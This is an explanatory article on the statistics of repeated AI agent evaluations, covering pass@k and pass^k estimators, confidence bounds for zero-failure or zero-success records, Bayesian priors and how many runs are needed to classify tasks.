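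Changing the agent's settings can also increase the number of mixed tasks even as it improves the agent. On *CoworkerBench*, raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5.5 from low to maximum cut the share of tasks it never solved from 63% to 29%. The share it always solved rose from 7% to 24%, and the mixed share rose from 30% to 47%.

The share of tasks with mixed results grows with the number of runs. If a task has success probability p, the chance of seeing both outcomes in n runs is 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n. A task with p = 0.1 has a 27% chance of giving mixed results in three runs and an 88% chance in 20. If Li and colleagues had stopped after three runs, they would have found mixed results on about 11% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra instead of 25%, and on just under 40% for Kimi-K3 instead of 80%. The three-run shares from *CoworkerBench* are therefore not comparable with the 20-run shares from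 Thinkingbox.

However, some tasks remain unsolved even with more runs. In one set of 48 tasks from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the small coding agent failed 34 in all six of its runs. After 24 runs, including runs by modified versions of the agent, 28 were still unsolved.

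## How do success estimates change as runs are added?

A tester who has run a task n times can report the share of runs that succeeded, whether any run succeeded, or whether every run did. The share, c/n, has the same expected value, p, however many runs there are. More runs only make it more precise. Its standard error, the typical distance between c/n and p, is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

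Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs.

As the tester adds runs, the other two reports can each change only once: "solved at least once" from no to yes, because no later failure cancels a success, and "solved every time" from yes to no. The table follows two tasks, with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, for which c/n has the same standard error.

| Runs | Standard error of c/n | Chance of at least one success (p = 0.1) | Chance of success every time (p = 0.9) |
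|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 41% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 65% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 88% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

After one run, the tester will probably list the p = 0.1 task as unsolved and the p = 0.9 task as solved every time. After 50 runs, both will almost certainly have mixed results, although the agent hasn't changed. A label based on "at least once" or "every time" therefore means little unless the tester also gives the number of runs.

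### pass@k and pass^k

One way round this is to choose a number k and estimate what would happen in k runs, even if the tester has made more than that. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks, is pass@k. The probability that all k succeed, averaged over tasks, is pass^k. For a single task they equal 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k, but the tester does not know p and has to estimate both from c successes in n runs. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for one task are:

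pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs and the tester wants to estimate pass@2 and pass^2. The five runs form ten pairs, of which three contain two successes, six contain one success and one failure, and one contains two failures. The estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3.

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. Any two independent runs both succeed with probability p², so the expected share of pairs with two successes is also p², even though the pairs overlap. The same argument works for any k up to n. The formulas can't be used when k is larger than n, because n runs are too few to form a set of k.

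According to *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark of programming problems, Kulal and colleagues introduced pass@k in 2019 for models that write short programs. They generated k programs per problem and checked whether any passed the tests, which gave noisy results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) added an unbiased estimator that uses all n programs generated for each problem, so studies with different n can be compared fairly. StarCoder's developers, for example, generated 200 programs per problem with open models and 20 with commercial ones.

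*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for agents, which measures the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. One success among many attempts is useful in programming, where tests can pick out a working program, but a customer service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. On the benchmark's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs but had only about a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task.

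If p had been 0.61 on every retail task, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8 ≈ 0.02). It was much higher because the agent solved some tasks almost every time, which raised the average of p^8. Pass^k and pass@k therefore have to be calculated from the success count for each task and can't be worked out from a benchmark's average score.

### How far the two measures move apart

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures from their ten runs per task on SWE-Bench-Verified. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. They estimated that it would solve 52.9% in at least one of five runs and 15.5% in all five, so five runs would give mixed results on about 37% of tasks. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent. It solved 63.5% in an average run, and the estimates were 76.2% for at least one of five runs and 49.1% for all five, which leaves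 about 27% mixed.

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k a pessimistic one. These bounds apply only to the chosen k, because both would have been further from the average with ten runs instead of five.

Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, report both measures for every k from 1 to 8. Each of their 45 tasks gives an agent the files of an invented company, 179 on average, and a spreadsheet in which auditors record what they checked and concluded. The grader makes about ten checks per spreadsheet, and a run succeeds only if it passes all that apply. Huang and colleagues ran eleven models eight times on every task. Three of them succeeded in 27.5% to 29.4% of runs:

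| Model | One run | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

With eight runs per task, pass^8 is the share of tasks that a model solved in every run. Out of 45 tasks, the number solved in every run was zero for Kimi K3, seven for GLM-5.2, and eight for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini had the lowest average success rate of the eleven models, but its pass^8 matched those of Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in 47% and 44% of runs.

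Gemini's pass^k levels off early because most of its successes come from a few tasks that it almost always solves. Difficulty also varied widely by type of audit work. Across all models, agents succeeded in 94.5% of runs when checking that a list of accounting entries was complete, but in only 4.2% of runs when checking money owed by customers.

For other models, eight runs were too few for pass^k to level off. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 66% of single runs, and its pass^k was still falling, from 0.34 at k = 7 to 0.31 at k = 8. With more runs, it would probably have failed at least once on some of the 14 tasks it had solved in all eight runs.

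Claude Opus 5.5 produced at least one passing spreadsheet on 87% of the audit tasks, but the passing one can be hard to identify because a failed spreadsheet can still pass most of the individual checks. Kimi K3 failed 71% of its runs, yet it passed more than 85% of the checks on average, as did every other model. Huang and colleagues conclude that a professional still has to review the work.

### The plug-in estimator

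A simpler estimate of pass^k, called the plug-in estimator, replaces p with c/n to give (c/n)^k. It is too high on average because a lucky count raises the estimate more than an equally unlucky count lowers it.

For example, suppose p = 0.5 and the tester makes two runs. The true chance that both succeed is 0.25. The tester sees no successes a quarter of the time, one success half of the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The plug-in estimates are 0, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.375. The unbiased estimates are 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.25. The plug-in version of pass@k is instead too low on average, as Chen and colleagues point out. Here it averages 0.625, while the true chance of at least one success is 0.75.

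The error can be large when k is close to n. If an agent solves a task in 19 of 20 runs, the plug-in estimate of pass^20 for that task is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. That is correct if p really is 0.95, but at that p the agent will often succeed in all 20 runs, which gives an estimate of 1. Over many repetitions of the 20 runs, the plug-in estimate for such a task averages about 0.52.

Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimator for the 20 runs per task on Thinkingbox. They acknowledge that it is biased but prefer it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, and so barely separates models on difficult tasks. At k = 20, the plug-in estimate hardly separates them either, because a task solved in half of the runs gets an estimate of about one millionth. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from tasks that the model solved 17 to 19 times.

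The effect on the published figures varies by model. GPT-5.4 has a pass^20 of 30.6% by the plug-in formula, but it solved only 128 of the 507 tasks (25.2%) in all 20 runs. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures are 6.0% and 3.6%. Grok-4.3 has a pass^20 of 0.7%, although it solved no task in all 20 runs.

Claude Opus 5's printed pass^20 of 47.53% is exactly 241 of 507, the share of tasks it always solved, so it appears to leave out the partial credit for its 160 mixed tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 46.89% includes such credit. The two models are 0.6 points apart by the printed figures but 2.0 points apart by their counts of always-solved tasks (241 and 231), which are the safer basis for comparing models.

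### How "hard" and "easy" tasks change labels

In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tracked a set of task labels as the number of runs grew. They wanted to find tasks that a simple web agent never solves, so they could test planning methods on them. They used 381 tasks from WebArena, where agents use working copies of websites such as an online shop, and ran the agent five times with each of five models, for 25 attempts per task.

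They called a task easy if all 25 attempts succeeded, hard if all 25 failed, and medium otherwise. They then worked out what the labels would have been with fewer runs per model:

| Runs per model | Attempts per task | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 188 | 149 | 38 |
| 5 | 25 | 158 | 209 | 14 |

The number of hard tasks fell by 16% and the number of easy tasks by 63%. The number of hard tasks had not levelled off after five runs per model, and Zambrano and colleagues expect that more runs could reduce it further. They therefore describe the 158 tasks as hard only for these models and this number of runs.

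The published counts for one run per model add up to 375, not 381. Adding the six missing tasks would not reverse the decline in hard or easy tasks, because it could only raise their starting numbers or leave them unchanged. The omission does make the growth in medium tasks uncertain. The published counts show an increase of 60, but only 54 tasks left the other two groups.

Zambrano and colleagues also report that the hard group overlapped more and more with the final one as runs were added. Extra runs can only remove tasks from the hard group, so every earlier group contains the whole final group, and the overlap has to grow as the extra tasks drop out. The growing overlap is therefore not evidence that the labels were settling.

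Even the top row of the table uses five attempts per task, one by each model. With only one attempt by one model, there would be no medium group, because every task would be either solved or unsolved.

Using five models also makes the medium group larger than randomness alone would. If GPT-4.1 always solves a task and GPT-4o mini never does, the task counts as medium, although neither model is inconsistent. The results for each model separate the two effects:

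| Model (five runs) | Never solved | Mixed | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 213 | 81 | 87 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 216 | 103 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 219 | 88 | 74 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | 240 | 87 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 268 | 84 | 29 |

Individual models had mixed results on 21% to 27% of tasks, while the combined labels put 55% of tasks in the medium group. Of the 213 tasks that GPT-4.1 never solved, another model solved 55 at least once. A developer who uses only GPT-4.1 would learn more from that model's results than from the combined labels.

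### Achievement and consistency

Zambrano and colleagues also split the success rate into two factors. The Achievement Rate is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once. Solved-Task Consistency is the share of successful runs on those tasks alone. Multiplied together, they give the success rate:

success rate = Achievement Rate × Solved-Task Consistency

In one example, an agent attempts three tasks five times each. It solves one task twice and never solves the other two. The success rate is 2 of 15 runs, or 13.3%. The Achievement Rate is one of three tasks, or 33.3%, and the Solved-Task Consistency is two of the five runs on the solved task, or 40%.

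Splitting the success rate into Achievement Rate and consistency shows whether an agent succeeds rarely on many tasks or often on a few, but both factors change with the number of runs. As the tester adds runs, the Achievement Rate can rise but not fall. The expected success rate stays the same, so consistency falls as the Achievement Rate rises. With one run per task, consistency is always 100%, because the agent solved each solved task on its only run.

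On the audit tasks, Kimi K3's success rate of 0.29 splits into 0.29 × 1.00 for one run, 0.41 × 0.70 for two, 0.51 × 0.57 for four and 0.58 × 0.50 for eight. The second factor, consistency, falls as runs are added. If Kimi K3's consistency were measured over two runs and another model's over eight, the gap between them would reflect the number of runs as much as the models.

Even over the same number of runs, models with nearly the same Achievement Rate and consistency can differ in how many tasks they solve every time, which matters to users. Over eight runs, GLM-5.2 had an Achievement Rate of 0.58 and a consistency of 0.51, nearly the same as Kimi K3. But GLM-5.2 solved seven tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi K3 failed every task at least once.

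Consistency also covers a different set of tasks for each agent. In the planning experiments, the agent with the highest consistency, 85%, used Qwen 2.5-VL both to write a step-by-step plan and to carry it out. It solved only four of the 158 hard tasks, with 17 successes in 20 runs on those tasks. Another agent, which used GPT-4.1-mini to plan and Gemini 2.5 Flash to carry out the plan, had a consistency of only 47%, but it solved 17 tasks and succeeded 40 times. Its consistency was lower partly because it sometimes solved tasks that the Qwen agent never did.

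### Why n runs do not settle pass@k beyond n

A tester may want to predict results for many more runs than the budget allows. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, September 2026) proves that n runs per task generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

Two large benchmarks with different mixes of tasks can give the same results, apart from chance, when a tester runs every task twice. For example, in benchmark A, a quarter of the tasks are impossible for the agent and the rest have p = 2/3. In benchmark B, the agent always solves a quarter of the tasks and the rest have p = 1/3. In both benchmarks, the agent is expected to succeed twice on a third of the tasks, once on a third and never on a third.

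In ten runs of each task, however, the agent would leave 25% of the tasks in A unsolved and only 1.3% of those in B. A third run of each task would help the tester tell A from B, but adding more tasks would not. With three runs, the agent would succeed every time on 22% of the tasks in A and 28% of those in B.

The general proof follows the same idea. Running each task n times gives the average of p over all tasks, the average of p², and so on up to the average of p^n. Calculating pass@k requires these averages up to p^k. When k is larger than n, some of them are missing, and different sets of tasks can have the same first n averages but differ in the next. Pass@k can sometimes still be calculated. For instance, if we knew that no task ever gave mixed results, every p would be 0 or 1, and pass@k would be the same for every k.

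Singh and Singh used public 2024 data in which two Llama-3 models answered each of 127 to 140 problems 10,000 times. The problems were mathematics and programming questions with single answers, not agent tasks. Singh and Singh treated the observed success rates as the true values of p and calculated ranges for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 runs, given only 16 runs per problem. The ranges assume unlimited problems of the same kind.

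| Model and problem set | Unsolved after 1,000 runs | Range compatible with 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71% | 50% to 78% |

The top of the range is about 1.5 times the bottom for CodeContests and more than 2,600 times the bottom for the larger model on MATH. With 64 runs per problem, the top and bottom of each range are nearly equal. For the larger model on MATH, the range is 3.1% to 3.2%.

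Real benchmarks have a limited number of tasks, which adds uncertainty. Singh and Singh give a simple interval, valid for any set of tasks, that depends only on the share of tasks the agent never solved in n runs. For the larger model on MATH, with 128 problems and 16 runs each, the interval typically ranges from nearly zero to 27.5%.

The proof applies to results pooled over tasks drawn from a larger population. On a fixed list of tasks, each task has its own success probability p, which we can estimate directly from its runs. But 16 failures cannot rule out p = 0.001, which would give a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 runs.

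Forecasters get past the limit by assuming a shape for the spread of p across tasks. The Beta-Binomial model, which Kazdan and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2025, assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a family of smooth curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, a and b. The forecaster chooses the values that best fit the observed counts. If B is the standard beta function, the forecast for the share of tasks unsolved after k runs is:

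share unsolved = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

The forecast can be accurate far beyond n if the assumption holds, but otherwise it can be wrong even when the model fits the observed runs perfectly. For benchmarks A and B, the model fits the two-run results exactly with a = b = 1, which makes every value of p equally common. It then forecasts that 9% of tasks will remain unsolved after ten runs, but the true figures are 25% for A and 1.3% for B.

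Singh and Singh tested the forecasting model on the Llama-3 data with the equivalent of 64 runs per problem. On three of the four problem sets, its forecasts of the unsolved share were moderately too high. For the larger Llama-3 model on MATH, it forecast that 4.3% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 runs, compared with an estimate of 3.0% from the full data. On GSM8K it forecast 0.001%, about 200 times too low. Almost all of the remaining failure came from one problem, which the Llama-3 model solved in 13 of 10,000 runs, while it solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to such a set gives almost no weight to a single very hard problem.

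Singh and Singh allow such forecasts but want testers to report them separately from direct estimates and state the assumptions. The best evidence for a forecast is its accuracy on runs not used to fit it. To check a forecast for 1,000 runs, a tester would have to run at least some tasks 1,000 times.

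## What do no successes, or no failures, in n runs show?

If an agent succeeds in all five runs, the estimate of p, c/n, is 1, and if it fails all five, the estimate is 0. Other values of p could have produced either result, so the tester needs to know which values are plausible.

### The exact bounds

The chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, falls as p rises, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

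(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five failures in five runs, the upper bound on p is 0.45, because an agent with a higher p would fail all five runs less than 5% of the time. Similarly, an agent succeeds n times in a row with probability p^n, so the lower bound after n successes is 0.05^(1/n), or 0.55 for five runs.

| Runs | All succeed: p is at least | All fail: p is at most | Shortcut for all failures, 3/n |
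|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Many published labels are stronger than these bounds support. *AOI* calls a task "consistently solved" after five successes in five runs, but p could be as low as 0.55. The best agent on *CoworkerBench* solved half of the tasks in all three runs, but p for any one of those tasks could be as low as 0.37. Even after Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on each of 241 business tasks, it could still fail any one of them about once in seven runs. *KISS Sorcar* calls tasks infeasible after as few as six failures, but p could then be as high as 0.39.

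The 5% is the error rate of the method. Whatever the true p, a tester who repeated the whole experiment many times would get a lower bound above p at most 5% of the time. The chance that a task with five successes has p above 0.55 also depends on how common tasks with p above 0.55 were to begin with, so it need not be 95%.

Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. For five successes in five runs, that interval starts at 0.48, while the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.55, so a tester should state which kind of bound a label is based on.

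### The rule of three

The shortcut in the last column, 3/n, is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The equation n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) then becomes np ≈ 3.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in 1983 with an example that *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits. A contrast dye for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new dye's risk, which is 12 times the old dye's risk. The absence of reactions therefore doesn't show that the new dye is safer.

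The shortcut is too rough for the small numbers of runs typical in agent testing. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it only for more than 30 cases. In one of the two letters in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne calculated that 3/n is at least 20% too high for fewer than nine cases and 7.8% too high for 20. With one or two runs, 3/n gives a probability above 1. Browne suggested 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound from three runs upwards.

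Browne's letter also gave the exact formula with 0.95 instead of 0.05. For five failures, this error would change the bound from 0.45 to 0.01. Winkler and colleagues corrected it in their reply and argued that people with computers no longer need easily remembered shortcuts.

Another problem is that combining several bounds makes the result too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this about the rule of three, and it also applies to the exact bounds. Suppose a job consists of two unrelated tasks, and an agent has solved each in five of five runs. Multiplying the two lower bounds gives a lower bound for the job of 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30. If the tester instead pairs up the runs and counts them as five successful jobs, the lower bound is 0.55. The product is lower because it uses the lowest plausible p for both tasks at once.

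### Intervals for mixed counts

When an agent succeeds in some runs and fails in others, p has both a lower and an upper bound. The usual textbook method is the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. It adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, with c/n standing in for the unknown p:

c/n ± z × √[(c/n)(1 − c/n) / n]

Setting z = 1.645 aims at a 5% error on each side. For three successes in five runs, the interval is 0.24 to 0.96. For five successes or none, the standard error is zero because 1 − c/n or c/n is zero, so the interval is 1 to 1 or 0 to 0. A single run always either succeeds or fails completely, so the formula gives an interval of zero width after one run, as if p were known exactly.

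Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true value. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation in large samples. The researchers simulated test results with true success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

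The normal approximation does far worse with only a few runs. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every count of successes from 0 to n is equally likely, so half of all three-run records and a third of all five-run records are all successes or all failures. For those records, the interval has zero width and misses p. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) had already shown in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the interval's error rate is erratic and that textbook rules for when it is safe to use are unreliable.

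Researchers still use normal intervals for single tasks. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a standard error of zero does not establish that p is 0 or 1, yet they use normal intervals to count the Thinkingbox tasks on which further training changed a model's success rate. With 20 runs before that training and 20 after, a drop from 20 successes to 16 would count as significant. But if training had no effect and four of the 40 runs failed, all four failures would come before training, or all four after, about 11% of the time.

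The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the exact bounds to mixed counts. For three successes in five runs, the lower bound is 0.19, the value of p at which three or more successes have a 5% chance. The upper bound is 0.92, the value at which three or fewer have a 5% chance. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this method in *CORE-RL* to decide whether to accept control software from an outside supplier, because its guarantee holds for any p and any number of runs. The guarantee requires independent runs, so they reset the simulator before each one.

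The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from c/n. It contains every p that lies within z standard errors of the observed share:

[c + z²/2 ± z × √(c(n − c)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The table compares the three methods, each aiming at a 5% error on either side.

| Method | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
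| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | 0.24 to 0.96 | 1 to 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.45 | 0.19 to 0.92 | 0.55 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.86 | 0.65 to 1 |

Critics of Clopper–Pearson say its intervals are wider than necessary. With p = 0.5 and five runs, the lower bound exceeds p only 3% of the time, not the allowed 5%. Thulin (2013) derives formulas for the extra width and runs the method requires in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and so do Brown and colleagues for small samples.

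However, the Wilson interval does not guarantee its stated coverage for any particular p. An agent with p = 0.64 succeeds five times out of five 11% of the time, which gives a Wilson lower bound of 0.65, above the true value. Errors like this tend to average out over many tasks with different values of p. The exact bound is safer for a claim that an agent reliably solves one particular task.

### Updating a prior

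Confidence bounds use only the results of the runs, but a tester often knows something about the task beforehand, such as how the agent does on similar tasks. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of p before the runs. The observed number of successes then updates the prior.

Suppose an agent has p = 0.99 on half of a set of tasks and p = 0.70 on the other half, and the tester picks a task at random. The agent succeeds in five of five runs with probability 0.99^5 = 0.951 on a stronger task and 0.70^5 = 0.168 on a weaker one. Since the two kinds are equally common, the chance that the task is a weaker one is:

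P(weaker, given 5 of 5) = 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.951) = 0.15

After 14 successes in 14 runs, the chance that the task is a weaker one falls to 0.8%. A single failure raises that chance sharply. After four successes in five runs, it is 88%.

This chance depends heavily on the prior. If only 10% of the tasks were weaker, a task that succeeded in all five runs would have a 2% chance of being one of them. If 90% were weaker, the chance would be 61%. The exact lower bound on the success rate is 0.55 in all three cases.

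The calculation also assumes that p is either 0.99 or 0.70. An agent with p = 0.9 succeeds in 14 of 14 runs 23% of the time, and the tester would then be more than 99% sure that p is 0.99.

The same method works for records without a success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how probable the record is under two hypotheses and multiplies the prior odds by the ratio. If a task is either impossible for the agent or has p = 0.1, each failed run multiplies the odds that it is solvable by 0.9. Starting from even odds, five failures leave a 37% chance that the agent can solve the task, and 25 failures leave 7%. If a solvable task would instead have p = 0.01, 25 failures still leave 44%. As Kaur notes, the rarer an event is, the less its absence from a record shows that it can't happen.

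### Disagreements over the prior

A tester rarely knows that p has one of two values, so the usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After c successes in n runs, the parameters become a + c and b + n − c, as if the tester had started with a successes and b failures. Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every value of p is equally plausible at the start. With this prior, three successes in five runs give an interval of 0.27 to 0.85, almost the same as Wilson's.

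*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for language models that answer each question several times. The paper proves that, with a uniform prior, the approach ranks models in the same order as their average scores. Its advantage over the average is therefore that it provides a measure of uncertainty that still works when there are few runs and when all of them succeed or all fail.

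The main objection to Bayesian methods is that no prior is neutral. After five successes in five runs, the uniform prior gives a 47% chance that p is at least 0.9. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another standard choice for a tester with no prior knowledge, gives 71%. Winkler and colleagues found a similar problem when no events had occurred. After ten cases, the 95% upper limit ranged from nearly zero to 0.24, depending on which supposedly uninformative prior they used.

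They conclude that analysts should put what they really know into the prior. In the dye example, a prior based on the old dye's risk gives an upper limit of 0.11% instead of 1.8%. But much of that improvement comes from the prior, which alone gave a limit of 0.75%, before the 167 patients were counted. Bowyer and colleagues accept that such priors can narrow an interval but warn that the choice of prior can be arbitrary and bias the result.

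Eddings, in the other 2002 letter, objects to representing ignorance by a probability distribution. He would instead report the ratio of the observed record's probability under each value of p to its probability under the best-fitting value. For a clean record, the values of p with a ratio of at least 1/20 are exactly those within the 95% bound. Winkler and colleagues agree that this ratio is worth reporting, but reply that people usually have to make a decision, which requires the probability of each value of p.

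Winkler and colleagues also argue that a cautious bound can mislead when used as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if calculated using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their lower Bayesian estimate of that rate.

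For agents, too, the right bound depends on the decision. After five failures, the upper bound of 0.45 on the success rate is a cautious estimate for someone worried that the agent can carry out an attack, but a very optimistic one for someone deciding whether to let it run payroll.

### Records pooled over several models

Zambrano and colleagues called a web task hard if each of five models failed it in all five runs. For 25 failures in 25 runs, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.11 on the success rate, but that bound would apply to a single agent only if the same agent had made all 25 runs.

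Each of the five models had no successes in five runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.45 on its p. If one model had p = 0.45 and the other four had p = 0, there would still be a 5% chance that all 25 runs fail. The bound of 0.11 does hold for the average p of the five models, because for a given average, 25 failures are most likely when all five have the same p.

Using one model's results as a prior for another also mixes the records of different agents. Hariri and colleagues suggest using runs of an older version of a model as the prior for a newer one, and their procedure weights old and new runs equally. If the old version solved a task in 2 of 20 runs and the new version solved it in 5 of 5, the new version's estimated success rate would be only 0.30. A prior based on the same agent's results on other tasks avoids mixing models, but the tester must estimate how p varies across tasks.

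## How many runs separate the three kinds of task?

The number of runs needed to separate unsolved, sometimes solved and reliably solved tasks depends on which two success probabilities the tester wants to tell apart and how often they are willing to be wrong. Five runs are enough to tell an agent that always fails from one that succeeds half the time, but telling a success probability of 0.85 from 0.9 takes more than 450.

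### From unsolved to sometimes solved

One success is enough to show that a task is solvable, so the tester needs enough runs to make a success likely. No number of runs can do this for every p above zero, so the tester has to choose the smallest p worth detecting. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the number of runs n must satisfy:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Smallest p worth detecting | Runs for a 95% chance of a success | The same number of runs without a failure rules out |
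|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | p of 0.5 or less |
| 0.2 | 14 | p of 0.8 or less |
| 0.1 | 29 | p of 0.9 or less |
| 0.05 | 59 | p of 0.95 or less |
| 0.01 | 299 | p of 0.99 or less |

When p is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of runs needed. Changing the accepted error has less effect. For p = 0.1, a tester who accepts a 10% chance of missing the task needs 22 runs instead of 29, and one who accepts only 1% needs 44.

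The right p depends on how much a rare success matters. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred runs is no use for payroll, but an attacker who runs it a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success. At $3.70 a run, the average cost in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, looking for such rare successes with 299 runs of one task costs about $1,100.

The tester can stop at the first success, which reduces the average number of runs for tasks that the agent can solve. With a limit of 29 runs, a task with p = 0.1 takes between nine and ten runs on average, while an impossible task always takes all 29.

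### From sometimes to reliably solved

The last column of the table comes from the same calculation with successes and failures swapped. An agent with p = 0.8 succeeds in 14 straight runs only 4% of the time (0.8^14 = 0.044). A tester who sees that result can therefore call the task reliably solved, with 0.8 as the threshold.

Although this rule rarely accepts a bad agent, it often rejects good ones. An agent with p = 0.95 passes all 14 runs only 49% of the time. The stricter rule of 59 runs accepts an agent with p = 0.99 55% of the time, and an agent would need a p of about 0.9991 to pass it 95% of the time.

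To limit both errors, the tester has to choose two values of p before the runs start. One is too low to accept, and the other is high enough that rejecting the agent would be a mistake. The tester also has to allow some failed runs.

### Plans that allow failures

Suppose p = 0.5 is too low and p = 0.9 is good enough. The plan with the fewest runs that keeps the chance of accepting an agent at p = 0.5 and the chance of rejecting one at p = 0.9 each at 5% or less is to run the task 13 times and accept the agent if it fails at most three times.

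The plan can be checked by hand. If p = 0.5, all 2^13 = 8,192 sequences of 13 outcomes are equally likely. One of them has no failures, 13 have one, 78 have two and 286 have three. These add up to 378 sequences, so the probability of wrongly accepting the agent is 378/8,192, or 4.6%.

If p = 0.9, the binomial formula gives a 25.4% chance of no failures, 36.7% of one, 24.5% of two and 10.0% of three. The plan therefore accepts the agent 96.6% of the time and wrongly rejects it 3.4% of the time.

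Twelve runs are not enough to reliably tell an agent with p = 0.5 from one with p = 0.9. If the tester allows three failures, the agent with p = 0.5 passes 7.3% of the time, and allowing only two makes the agent with p = 0.9 fail 11% of the time.

The same method gives plans for higher standards:

| Too low | Good enough | Runs | Failures allowed | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
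| 0.5 | 0.9 | 13 | 3 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 50 | 5 | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 2.3% |

These error rates apply at the two named values and are lower for agents whose p lies outside that range. Between the two values, the result depends largely on chance. The 13-run plan accepts an agent with p = 0.7 about 42% of the time. A tester who doesn't want to accept such an agent should set the lower value at 0.7 and use more runs.

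A quick approximation shows how the cost grows. If p₀ is the value that is too low and p₁ the one that is good enough, and both errors are 5%, then:

n ≈ 1.645² × [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

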